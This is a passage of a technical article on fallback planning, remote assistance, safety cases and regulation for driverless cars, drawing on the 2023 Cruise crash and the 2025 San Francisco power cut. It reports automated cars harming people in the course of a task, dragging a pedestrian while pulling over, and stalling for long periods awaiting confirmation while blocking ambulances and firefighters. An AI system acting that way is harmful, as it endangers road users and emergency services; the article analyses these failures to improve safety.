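The forward model can be wrong about what someone will do. Suppose a car is traveling at 10 m/s, and a pedestrian 30 meters ahead will be out of its lane in two seconds if she keeps walking. The car needs three seconds to reach her, so the planner holds its speed. After 1.5 seconds she stops in the lane. The car is now 15 meters away, too close to brake gently, but an emergency stop at 8 m/s² would take only about 11 meters, including 5 meters traveled in the half-second before the brakes act. The best remedy is a branching plan that also allows for her stopping, because it would have slowed the car earlier. No plan can allow for every movement, so designers have to decide which ones are likely enough to include.

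A planner that searches for the best plan also tends to choose plans that the forward model has misjudged. Suppose it simulates 1,000 paths, and 200 of them are dangerous because they pass too close to something. If the model misses the danger in 1% of these, two dangerous paths look safe. Those two may also be the fastest of the paths that look safe, because they take shortcuts that the safe ones avoid, and then the planner will choose one of them. Simulating fewer paths would reduce this risk, but planners in the interPlan tests did better with more maneuvers to choose from. A better remedy is to check the chosen path with a second model that makes different mistakes, and to penalize paths whose outcome is uncertain.

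The cost function may lack a rule that the situation requires. A car looking for a place to stop might choose the empty space behind a parked ambulance. The car's simulations would show no collision and no blocked traffic, but the paramedics need that space to load a patient. Designers can add a rule for this case, but they will not anticipate every such rule. A person can supply a missing rule on the spot if the car is programmed to request help.

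Planning also takes time. At 15 m/s, a car travels 4.5 meters during 300 milliseconds of planning, and a crowded scene usually takes longer to simulate than an empty one. The car can cut a tree search short or use a stored plan for stopping. The planner can also start its simulations from where the car will be when the new plan is ready.

In dense traffic, a planner may reject every action as unsafe. Suppose two groups of pedestrians stand 6 meters apart, and a car 2 meters wide would reach the gap in five seconds. If the forward model allows each group to drift into the gap at up to half a meter per second, only 1 meter of it is certain to be free when the car arrives. The planner rejects the gap and, if nothing changes, will keep rejecting it in every later cycle. Trautman and Krause named this the "freezing robot" problem in 2010. They argued that better predictions of each person's movement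 would not solve it, because people in a crowd make room for one another. They proposed predicting the robot's and the people's movements jointly, so that the model includes this cooperation. A car that relies on cooperation can hit someone who has not noticed it, so it should approach slowly and continue only if people do make room.

The planner may use the same perception system as the learned policy. If glare hides a stopped truck from the cameras, both will treat the road as empty. A separate sensor, or a simple detector that reports occupied space without identifying what is there, gives the car another chance to detect the truck.

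When the planner freezes or runs out of time, it has no acceptable plan, so the car can detect the problem. The other failures produce a plan that looks safe, so nothing triggers the car's last resort.

### Where a driverless car can stop

A driverless car that cannot continue its trip is supposed to reach a *minimal risk condition*. SAE International, which sets engineering standards for vehicles, defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that, despite its name, the condition does not have to carry the lowest possible risk.

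| Maneuver | What the car must still be able to do | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Brake in its lane | Brake and steer along the lane | Another vehicle hits it from behind, or it blocks an emergency vehicle |
| Pull over | Find a free space and check that the way there is clear | It hits someone it has not detected |
| Leave the road | Keep driving, perhaps for several minutes | The original problem causes a crash on the way |

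Each maneuver in the table demands more of the car than the one above it. At 65 mph, stopping at a gentle 2.5 m/s² takes about 12 seconds, while reaching an exit a mile away takes about 55. A car that has lost its cameras should probably brake in its lane, but one that can detect everything around it and cannot make sense of a road closure has time to look for a better option. Aurora (2026) gives pulling off the freeway as an example of what its truck would do if it asked for remote assistance and nobody responded.

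A lookahead planner can help choose among these maneuvers by simulating each one. Its cost function must cover what happens after the car has stopped, including the risk of a rear-end collision and the harm from blocking the road. The planner also needs information about what is around the car, which a robotaxi in San Francisco lacked in 2023.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On the night of October 2, 2023, a driverless Cruise car was waiting at a red light in the lane next to the curb, beside a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, a pedestrian started across the far side of the intersection against the signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane, then stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car.

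Koopman reconstructed the sequence from reports that Cruise commissioned from a law firm and an engineering consultancy. The times are relative to the moment the Cruise car hit her.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.7 s | The software predicts that she will cross the car's lane. The car keeps accelerating. |
| −4.8 s | Her predicted path and the Nissan's are consistent with a collision, but the software does not consider one. |
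| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph. |
| −2.0 s | The software loses track of her, and afterwards detects her only intermittently. |
| −0.78 s | She enters the car's lane 21.5 feet ahead. Braking now would avoid her. |
| −0.25 s | The software commands braking and steering. |
| 0 s | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and a front wheel then runs over her. The software classifies the crash as a side impact. |
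| 1.78 s | The car stops. |
| 1.83 s | The car begins to pull over, dragging her. |
| 8.8 s | The car stops for good, with a tire on her leg. |

The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It might have continued for as much as 100 feet, but her body caused a wheel to slip, and the software responded by slowing the car to a stop. She suffered serious injuries.

Several of the failures described above contributed to the crash. The forward model correctly predicted that she would leave the car's lane, so the car more than doubled its speed while she was still in that lane. The model did not allow for a collision in the next lane. The software then lost track of her, so it had no record of a person who might be under the car. The simplest part of the system did better, detecting occupied space ahead and triggering the emergency braking even though the software could no longer reliably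 identify what was there.

The pull-over also served no purpose. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the consultants found the car had misjudged its location and did not detect that it was already in the lane next to the curb.

Lookahead would not have prevented the dragging if the planner had used the same description of the scene. In its simulations, nobody would have been under the car, and pulling over would have cleared the lane without penalty. A planner that allowed for what it might have missed could have decided differently. If dragging someone carries a penalty of 1,000 and blocking the lane a penalty of 5, the car should stay where it is whenever the probability that someone is underneath exceeds 0.5%. The probability is surely above that just after a car has hit something it classified as a possible person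 and then lost track of it.

Cruise staff called this kind of accident "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical", according to the law firm's report. Koopman replies that driverless cars will keep meeting events their designers considered unforeseeable, so the response to a collision must not depend on having foreseen it. He recommends that the car confirm where every nearby pedestrian is before it moves again, and wait briefly for remote assistance. The consultants conceded that an alert human driver would not have driven on without checking.

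A short wait might have been enough, because remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact and could see from the video that it had hit a pedestrian. But by then the car was already pulling over. Koopman suspects that public criticism of robotaxis that stopped and blocked traffic had encouraged Cruise to get its cars out of the way quickly.

The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. Cruise acknowledges that one of the department's stated reasons was that the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. In November, the company recalled 950 cars and told regulators it had developed a software update to fix the problem, according to Cruise (2023).

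Other companies face the same choice between moving and staying put. In a February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, Waymo explained that its cars alert a remote operator about a tenth of a second after detecting a collision, but are designed to pull over whether or not the operator confirms it. Pulling over is safe only if the car can reliably rule out that someone is underneath.

### Asking a person for help

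Remote assistance gives a stopped or uncertain car access to human judgment. At Waymo, the car sends a question, and the company assigns it to an agent with the right training. The agent may only have to say whether the cabin is clean, or may have to suggest a path around an obstacle. Waymo says the car usually resolves the question by itself before the agent answers. The car checks any advice it receives and can reject it.

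Most companies do not let remote staff drive, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on answers from seven companies. Tesla, however, lets its operators take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but by February 2026 it had used the tool only in training.

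A remote agent cannot prevent an imminent collision. Waymo's agents take "a matter of seconds" on average to answer, and a car at 15 m/s travels 45 meters in three seconds. Much of the public argument has been about *latency*, the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the agent. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a typical one-way latency of 150 milliseconds for its U.S. centers and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. Markey's office considers the longer delay a safety risk and notes that no federal standard sets a limit. Latency is a serious concern in remote driving, where a person has to react to moving traffic. When an agent advises a stopped car, a tenth of a second matters much less than how long the agent takes to understand the scene.

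The remote agent can also be wrong. Senator Markey's office cites a National Transportation Safety Board investigation, which found that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. Every company told Markey that its cars would ignore dangerous advice, but a car can reject advice only for reasons its software recognizes. The software may detect that a suggested path leads into a cyclist, yet accept advice that breaks a rule it misinterprets. If the car requested help because the software could not determine whether a rule applied, its check is least reliable for advice about that rule.

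None of the seven companies would disclose how often its cars request help. Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell how much of the cars' performance in unfamiliar situations comes from the staff rather than the software.

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go, and then wait for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, the outage caused a surge of requests, and the backlog left some cars standing in the road.

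Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account in a filing to the state's Public Utilities Commission. The first signals went dark by noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m., requests began to rise well above the usual level. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and sped up its efforts to park the cars or recall them to their depots.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the commission's definition of needing outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended when the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the cars in the rest. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. A summary by SFCTA (2026), the county transportation authority, refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure seems to be the number of stops rather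 than cars.

The same summary reports that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The Voice of San Francisco reports that city staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. Waymo could have suspended its service sooner. But Waymo had also built the cars to wait for an answer however long it took. Waymo says it introduced these confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. A short wait at a dark signal is sensible for a single car, but when hundreds of cars wait at once, they block traffic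 and delay the answers to one another's requests.

The cars had a safe action available in this case, since they crossed thousands of similar intersections. A planner would have helped only if Waymo had let the cars proceed without confirmation, or had made the penalty for waiting grow over time. With a growing penalty, a car might have crossed once the intersection was clearly free, or moved to the curb if it was not.

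Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in questions from cars about dark traffic signals. The company can also mark an area as having a power cut, so that cars there need to ask less often. This should work well in the next power cut, but it relies on someone identifying the kind of emergency.

Cars can also stall when the traffic lights are working. In a video posted in May 2026, two Waymo cars sat at a light through ten green phases while a driver waited behind them for 50 minutes, according to Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’*. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that San Francisco officials told CNN police officers are frequently called to stalled robotaxis. Waymo replied that such incidents occur in a tiny fraction of its millions of rides.

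### Why a small team can suddenly be too small

A simple calculation shows how quickly remote assistance can become overloaded. The figures here are illustrative and do not come from Waymo. The average number of agents at work is

agents occupied = cars × requests per car per minute × minutes per request

Suppose each request for help takes an agent one minute. On an ordinary day, if each of 1,000 cars needs help once every 50 hours, the fleet makes 20 requests an hour. Those take 20 minutes, or a third of one agent's time. During a power cut, if each of 800 cars needs help every ten minutes, the fleet makes 80 requests a minute. Those occupy 80 agents, which is 240 times the ordinary workload.

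If there are fewer than 80 agents, a queue forms. With 40 agents, the team answers 40 requests a minute, so each of the 800 cars gets an answer only once every 20 minutes. Since the cars would otherwise ask every ten minutes, they spend ten of those 20 minutes waiting.

| Agents available | Average wait | Cars waiting at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | None | 0 |
| 70 | 1.4 minutes | 100 |
| 40 | 10 minutes | 400 |
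| 20 | 30 minutes | 600 |

The table assumes that requests arrive evenly, but real requests come in bursts, which would make the waits longer. Cars that block one another add to the delay. Stanford CIS notes that some robotaxis were blocking others during the outage, so staff might have had to free certain cars first. That is difficult if the company's system handles each car separately.

Hiring enough agents for the worst hour would leave most of them idle nearly all the time. Reducing the number of requests is more effective. If cars in a marked power-cut area requested help at only one dark signal in ten, they would need eight agents instead of 80.

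A disaster could also cut the connection altogether. The December outage knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic lights, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo's cars are designed to pull over somewhere safe if they cannot keep a stable connection. After an earthquake, hundreds of cars might try to pull over at the same time, on streets that ambulances and fire engines also need. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, in which one event disables both the main method and its backup. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis will handle an earthquake properly.

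### Staffing and response-time rules

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one agent for every 43 cars. By the end of November the fleet had grown to about 4,488 cars, the number Rivers gives for Waymo's latest recall. If Waymo still had 70 agents on duty, each would be responsible for 64 cars. The ratio alone does not show whether 70 agents would be enough, because Waymo says its cars ask for help less often per mile as the software improves. In an emergency, Waymo's capacity to help its cars depends on how many extra agents it can call on. Waymo told a city hearing in March that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but it would not give numbers, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

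California has the most detailed rules. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announced in April 2026 that companies must respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials can also send electronic orders that require driverless cars to leave an area. The regulations also set qualification and training standards for remote drivers and remote assistants, according to the law firm Sidley's summary, *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

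The 30-second limit applies to people who call the company. It would have helped the dispatcher who waited 53 minutes, but it does not limit how long a car may wait at an intersection for an agent. A company could staff its phone line well enough to meet the rule and still leave its cars waiting in a long queue. The power to clear an area may help emergency crews more, if the cars can still receive the order and have a way out.

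Waymo has opposed a separate response-time standard for calls from passengers, arguing that staffing needs change as fleets grow and cars learn to handle more by themselves. Markey's office has announced a federal bill that would set standards for latency and for the location and qualifications of remote staff, and would require companies to report more about their work.

### How truck makers plan a stop

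A driverless truck has fewer places to stop than a car and usually travels on faster roads, so truck makers have it plan a stop before anything goes wrong. In *Fallback*, Duvallet describes Kodiak AI's design, in which the truck's planner continually produces two paths, one for continuing the trip and one for a controlled stop in a safe location. The controller, which turns a path into steering and braking, runs on a special safety computer, and each truck is to have two of these computers in case one fails.

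A monitoring system checks more than 1,000 components, including tires, sensors, wiring and software. When it detects a serious fault, the controller switches at once to the stopping path, so the truck does not brake blindly or have to work out a new plan after a sensor has failed. Kodiak tests the design by deliberately causing faults in simulation and on a test track, while the truck is on a curve or near other objects.

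This design handles computing time well, but a stored path can become outdated during a long stop, and a truck that has lost some of its sensors may not detect a vehicle that gets in its way. Following the stored path is safest if the remaining sensors can still trigger harder braking.

A cut cable or a flat tire also produces a clear signal that something is wrong, but an unfamiliar scene may not. If a truck misclassifies a closed lane as open, all 1,000 components can be working normally, so nothing triggers the monitor to switch to the stopping path. Aurora's trucks can refer an unusual road closure to a person, but only after detecting that it is unusual.

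## What evidence would show that the design is safe enough?

A company that wants to rely on lookahead in unfamiliar situations needs a *safety case*, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, with evidence for each claim. For a learned policy with a planner as a fallback, the argument has five claims.

| Claim | What would support it | What would defeat it |
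|---|---|---|
| Detection: the car detects unfamiliar situations in time | An independent search of recordings finds few that the trigger missed | Cars drive into closed lanes without raising an alarm |
| Action: the planner then finds an acceptable action | The planner copes with situations its designers had never seen | The planner enters a closed lane to avoid a smaller danger |
| Switching: handovers add little harm | Millions of unnecessary handovers cause no crashes | Cars brake for nothing and other vehicles hit them |
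| Independence: policy and planner rarely fail together | The planner succeeds in nearly every case where the policy fails | One sensing error misleads both |
| Risk: the remaining risk is acceptable | Total harm is below an agreed limit, with a margin for uncertainty | Harm exceeds the limit, or nobody can measure it |

The cause of an incident determines which claim it counts against. Waymo's June recall followed cases of its cars entering construction zones, for which American Bazaar (2026) gives two possible causes. If the cars failed to detect the closure signs, the detection claim was false. If they prioritized avoiding other hazards, the action claim was false, and a better detector would not have helped.

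### How the claims fit together

A simple formula combines the claims:

harm per million miles = U × [(1 − D) × h + D × k] + F × s

U is the number of situations per million miles that the policy cannot handle, and D is the share of them that the trigger detects in time. The chance of harm in such a situation is h if the policy stays in control and k if the planner takes over. F is the number of unnecessary handovers per million miles, and s is the extra chance of harm from each one.

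Suppose a car meets a situation its policy does not cover once every 10,000 miles, so U is 100 per million miles, and the policy causes harm in one of every 100 such situations. Without a fallback, the car causes one harmful event per million miles. Now add a trigger that detects 90% of these situations and a planner that causes harm in one of every 1,000 it handles. The rate falls to 100 × (0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.001), or 0.19 harmful events per million miles. More than half of these come from situations the trigger misses, so even a planner that never caused harm would only reduce the rate to 0.1.

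Unnecessary handovers could cancel the fallback's benefit. The hypothetical detector in the earlier section on triggers raises one false alarm every 100 seconds, which at an average speed of 30 mph would cause 1.2 million unnecessary handovers per million miles. If each one added a one-in-a-million chance of harm, they would cause 1.2 harmful events per million miles, more than the 0.81 the fallback would prevent.

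The independence claim affects k because k depends only on how often the planner fails in scenes the policy can't handle. A planner that fails once in 1,000 ordinary scenes may fail much more often in those scenes.

### How much a clean record proves

If uses of the fallback are independent and each has a probability p of causing harm, the chance of n harmless uses in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. It is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

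A fleet that uses the fallback once every 10,000 miles will use it 10,000 times in 100 million miles. If none of those uses causes harm, the upper bound on the rate of harm is 3/10,000, or 0.03% per use. A few harmful failures would raise the bound, but the record would still have some value.

| Harmful failures | 95% upper bound | Bound after 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 0.030% |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 0.047% |
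| 2 | 6.3/n | 0.063% |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 0.078% |

Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same reasoning to whole cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of American drivers.

The software is unlikely to stay the same for that long. Waymo's fleet had driven more than 220 million miles by the end of March 2026 (Quartz, 2026) and 271.3 million by the end of June, according to Waymo. At that pace, 100 million miles takes about six months. Bryan Reimer, a research scientist at MIT, says in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) that constant changes to Waymo's software and vehicles make it hard to draw firm conclusions from past miles. Strictly, every update to the planner restarts the count. A company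 could carry over some of the old evidence by rerunning the recorded uses with the new software and examining every case where its choice differs.

A fallback that takes over once in a million miles is used only 100 times in 100 million miles. If none of those uses causes harm, the upper bound on the risk is 3% per use, or 0.03 harmful events per million miles. A fallback used more often would have the same bound per mile after the same harm-free distance, because its lower bound per use would be offset by more uses. The bound per mile holds only while the fallback is used this rarely. If a power cut or a move to a new city made the situation that triggers it 100 times as common, the bound would rise to 3 events per million miles.

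The result also depends on what counts as harm. If only collisions and injuries count, none of the 11 closed-lane incidents that Rivers reports from the fall caused harm. Even if the 11 were independent, so few incidents would rule out only a chance of harm above about 24% per incident. Three of them happened on one day, so the 11 were probably not independent, which makes them even weaker evidence of safety.

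### Finding what the trigger missed

The trigger's alarms cannot show how many situations it missed. To estimate that number, a company needs people or software to search the same recordings again without access to the alarms.

Suppose reviewers find 50 unfamiliar situations in the recordings, and the trigger raised an alarm in 40 of them. Its estimated sensitivity is then 80%. If it raised 80 correct alarms in total, the recordings probably contain about 100 unfamiliar situations. The trigger and the reviewers together found 90, so both missed about ten.

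This estimate assumes that situations the trigger misses are no harder for the reviewers to find than any others. If the trigger and the reviewers tend to miss the same subtle scenes, the true number of misses is higher than estimated. Vision-language models could do some of the searching, since a model that needs 30 seconds per clip is too slow for driving but fast enough to search recordings.

To support the detection claim, the company also has to show that alarms come in time. For each situation, it has to work out the last moment when the planner could still have avoided harm, and count any later alarm as a miss.

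### The chance of something new

A record of past situations contains no examples of the kinds that have yet to occur. In 1953, the statistician I. J. Good published a way to estimate how common they are, based on an idea of Alan Turing's:

chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ N₁/N

N is the number of events so far, and N₁ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once. The formula works because an event removed at random from the record would look new compared with the rest only if it was the only one of its kind, which is true of N₁ of the N events.

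Suppose a fleet has used its fallback 1,000 times, and 80 kinds of situation have come up exactly once. The next use then has about an 8% chance of involving a new kind of situation. At one use per 10,000 miles, a new kind would appear about every 125,000 miles. A fleet that drives 50 million miles in three months, as Waymo's did in the spring, would meet about four new kinds a day.

Philip Koopman, who led the writing of the safety standard UL 4600, argued in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that fixing surprises one at a time may hardly improve safety. How much this helps depends on whether a car's surprises come from a few fairly common kinds or a great many rare ones. The illustrative figures below assume that, in both cases, a fleet starts with one surprise per 100,000 miles and engineers perfectly fix every kind it meets.

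| | Few kinds | Many kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Each kind occurs once in | 10 million miles | 10 billion miles |
| Kinds fixed after 100 million miles | 100 | About 1,000 |
| Share of the original risk that remains | Almost none | 99% |

With many rare kinds, the engineers do ten times as much work and remove 1% of the risk. The Good-Turing estimate can distinguish the two cases, because after 100 million miles it would be close to zero for the fleet with few kinds and about 99% for the fleet with many rare ones.

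Koopman's argument makes lookahead attractive, because a planner that can handle new kinds of situation does not need 100,000 separate fixes. For the same reason, a company should test the action claim by reporting how the planner did the first time each kind of situation came up, before any fixes were made. If the 1,000 uses included 200 kinds of situation and the planner got through all 200 first encounters without harm, the upper bound on the chance of harm in a new kind would be 1.5%. That is much weaker than the 0.3% bound for all 1,000 uses, but more relevant to a fallback.

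The estimate depends on how engineers sort events into kinds. Waymo's troubles in the fall were a failure to fix a known problem if every construction closure counts as the same kind, but many of those troubles were new if each arrangement of cones and trucks is a separate kind. Engineers should choose the kinds before they look at the results. The estimate is probably too low, because the record leaves out situations that the car never noticed.

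The mix of situations can also change. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes Waymo's cars still meeting unexpected situations as the company expands to 15 US cities and beyond. A Good-Turing estimate based on driving in Phoenix would be a poor predictor of how often the cars would meet new situations during their first winter in a northern city.

### When one cause defeats both methods

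If the policy and the planner each fail once in 1,000 cases, and the failures are independent, both fail once in a million. If a tenth of the policy's failures have a cause that also defeats the planner, both fail about once in 10,000 cases, which is 100 times as often. Engineers call the shared fraction β:

chance that both fail = β × p + (1 − β) × p × q

Here p is the policy's failure rate, and q is the planner's failure rate when there is no shared cause. With β = 0.1 and both rates at one in 1,000, the result is 0.000101. Reducing q to zero would lower it only to 0.0001. The company would lower it far more by removing shared causes, for example by giving the planner a separate sensor or a forward model trained on different data.

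Existing evidence gives little reason to assume that the learned planner and its fallback fail independently. In the Mosaic tests, when the verifier rejected the learned planner's path, it also rejected the rule-based planner's path about a third of the time. At that rate, a learned planner that failed once in 1,000 cases would leave the car without a good path about once in 3,000.

A company can measure the overlap by collecting the policy's failures and giving each one to the planner. If the planner handles 300 of them without a failure, the upper bound on the overlap is 1%. To support the one-in-a-million figure, it would have to handle 3,000 without a failure. The collection must include perception failures, because giving the planner the true position of every object would remove the most likely shared cause of failure from the test.

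Engineers can also deliberately introduce errors that could make both the learned policy and the planner fail, by hiding a pedestrian from the cameras or marking a closed ramp as open on the map. These tests show which errors make both fail, but not how often such errors happen.

### What fleet crash rates leave out

Waymo has the strongest road record of any driverless fleet. It reports 0.01 crashes with serious or fatal injuries per million miles, compared with 0.21 for average human drivers in the same areas. Over 271.3 million miles, its cars had about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58, a reduction of 95%. For three crashes in that distance, the table of bounds gives an upper limit of about 0.029 per million miles, a seventh of the human rate. The rate of crashes with any injury was 82% lower than for human drivers.

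These figures are good evidence for the risk claim on city streets, but much weaker evidence about unfamiliar situations, because rare situations have little effect on an average. If a situation occurs once in 10 million miles, the fleet would have met it about 27 times. If all three serious crashes had happened in that situation, the cars would have had a serious crash in one of every nine encounters, and Waymo would still report a 95% reduction.

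The average also leaves out dangerous behavior that doesn't lead to a crash. None of the 11 closed-lane incidents in the fall would appear in these crash statistics, although California considered the pattern an imminent hazard. Waymo's human benchmark also excludes freeways, where the incidents took place. According to Quartz, analysts also object that the cars travel only on roads Waymo has mapped in advance.

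A separate study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). The study covered about 50 million miles in four cities from 2021 through 2024. In one of them, Austin, Waymo's crash rate was higher than the human rate, though Waymo's newer figures show 84% fewer injury crashes there. The two Austin results cover different years and kinds of crash, so they do not necessarily conflict, but the combined rate for the four cities would not have shown that Austin was an exception.

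Crash rates also cannot show what lookahead contributed, because a fleet's good safety record might be due to its learned policy, its planner, its remote staff or its choice of roads. Waymo calls the data a retrospective validation, and uses the methods in its safety case to judge whether its cars are ready to drive.

### Tests that isolate the fallback

Other kinds of evidence can test the claims more directly, though each relies on an assumption that the test itself cannot check.

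| Evidence | Claims it tests best | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet crash rates | Risk | Future driving will resemble past driving |
| Simulation with the fallback on and off | Action, switching | Simulated sensors and road users behave like real ones |
| Staged tests | Detection, action | The staged situations resemble those the road will produce |
| Replayed incidents | Action, independence | Other road users would have reacted as the replay predicts |
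| Formal proof | Action, switching | The brakes, sensors and other road users stay within the stated limits |

Simulation is the only practical way to run the same scene twice, once with the fallback and once without. Suppose the policy alone crashes in 100 of 10,000 scenes, and the combined system crashes in 20. The fallback may have prevented 80 crashes and caused none, or prevented 85 and caused five. Only a scene-by-scene comparison can distinguish these cases, and the five crashes the fallback caused would be the best available evidence about switching to it. SafetyNet's published totals, for example, do not show how many collisions the safety layer caused.

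Engineers can compare a simulator's results with real driving before they trust it. If handovers happen three times as often on real streets as in simulation, the simulated scenes are too easy or the simulated sensors are too good. This comparison works well for common events, but it cannot confirm that the simulator accurately simulates a kind of event that has never happened.

A staged test on a closed track uses real sensors, brakes and tires. It is the best way to find out whether a car can recognize an officer's hand signals in low sun, which simulated images may not reproduce well. But staged tests are slow, and even 60 successes in a row show only that the failure rate is below about 5%, with 95% confidence. Designers also tend to stage situations they have already thought of. An independent tester who keeps the scenes secret until the day of the test can partly solve this.

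Engineers can replay a real incident by reconstructing the scene and letting the new software drive through it. Because the incident happened, the scenario is hard to dismiss as unrealistic. A replay of the Cruise crash, for example, could show whether a planner that allowed for the possibility that a person might be under the car would have stayed where it was. The replay becomes less reliable once the new software acts differently from the old, because engineers then have to guess how everyone else would have responded.

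Fixing a recorded incident may also do little to prevent the next one. Waymo updated its software after the construction-zone entries in the spring, but its cars entered closed lanes again in the fall. A sensible test of such an update would include a thousand variations of each recorded closure, with the cones, trucks and signs moved, and would hold back some closures so that the engineers could not tune the software to them.

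A formal proof covers infinitely many cases. For example, it can show that a car which always keeps 27 meters from a fallen tree, or switches to its brakes at that distance, will never hit the tree. The proof assumes a speed of 10 m/s, a delay of half a second, braking at 2.5 m/s² and a sensor that detects the tree. On an icy road where the car can brake at only 1 m/s², it would need 55 meters to stop, so the proof would no longer apply.

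Such assumptions are still useful because a car can monitor them. It can measure how hard it brakes, how late it detects objects and how fast pedestrians move, and record every value outside the assumed limits. A fleet records these violations much more often than it has crashes. If pedestrians exceed the assumed top speed once in 10,000 encounters, the engineers will know within days, probably before anyone is hurt.

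The switching claim should be the easiest to test on the road, since unnecessary handovers are common. At 1.2 handovers per mile, a fleet would need only 25 million miles to collect 30 million. If none caused harm, the upper bound on the rate of harm would be one in 10 million handovers. The independence claim is the hardest to test, because testing it requires many policy failures and a good policy rarely fails.

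### What standards and regulators require

UL 4600, a voluntary standard first published in 2020, comes closest to covering all five claims. It requires a safety case for the whole vehicle, including its learned parts, and lists many hazards and weak arguments for developers to consider. It also requires *safety performance indicators*, measurements that show whether a claim still holds once the cars are on the road. For the detection claim, one indicator could be the number of closures that cars enter without an alarm. The standard sets no numerical limit on risk, so a developer could follow it and still choose a limit that the public would reject.

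ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, typically cases such as a car misreading a closure. It divides scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers have to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and then show that the unknown ones are rare enough. These requirements apply to the detection, action and risk claims, and the Good-Turing estimate is one way to estimate how common the unknown scenarios are. A related standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in electronics and software and requires an analysis of failures that share a cause. Neither standard was written mainly for a policy and a planner that learned from the same recordings.

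A United Nations working party approved a draft regulation on automated driving systems in January 2026. The draft combines an audit of the company's safety management with a safety case, track and road tests, and monitoring after the cars enter service. It therefore addresses the detection, action and risk claims. A thorough assessor who knew enough about the design could also ask about switching and independence.

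Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a goal for the risk claim by requiring the government's safety principles to aim for safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. This standard is higher than the one in Waymo's comparison, because average crash rates include drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Reimer wants a still higher standard, and told Sataua that automated cars will have to be "magnitudes safer" as they expand. Neither standard sets a safety level for a situation that arises once in 10 million miles, where nobody has measured how well careful humans do.

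US federal rules mainly address the risk claim, and mostly after the cars are on the road. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal safety standard tests how a driverless car chooses its actions. NHTSA requires companies to report crashes, and it can investigate defects and order recalls. In its current school bus inquiry, NHTSA is examining whether Waymo's earlier fix worked, which is relevant to the detection and action claims. Claims Journal reports that NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board are also investigating a January crash in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

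California requires companies to have permits for self-driving cars, and its new regulations add stricter safety criteria for getting them, according to Sierra Daily News. When emergency officials close an area electronically, a company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. A company may lose its permit if its cars do not comply. The closure rule reduces risk by keeping cars out of some unfamiliar situations, whether or not the cars would have detected those situations.

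The state has also changed what it wants to measure. Companies used to report disengagements, in which a safety driver takes control because of a failure or some other concern. They did not have to report any for cars in commercial service. In February, California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) listed the measures that it proposed to collect instead:

- System failures and immobilized cars would provide evidence about the action claim, because a planner that finds no acceptable path may leave the car standing in the road.
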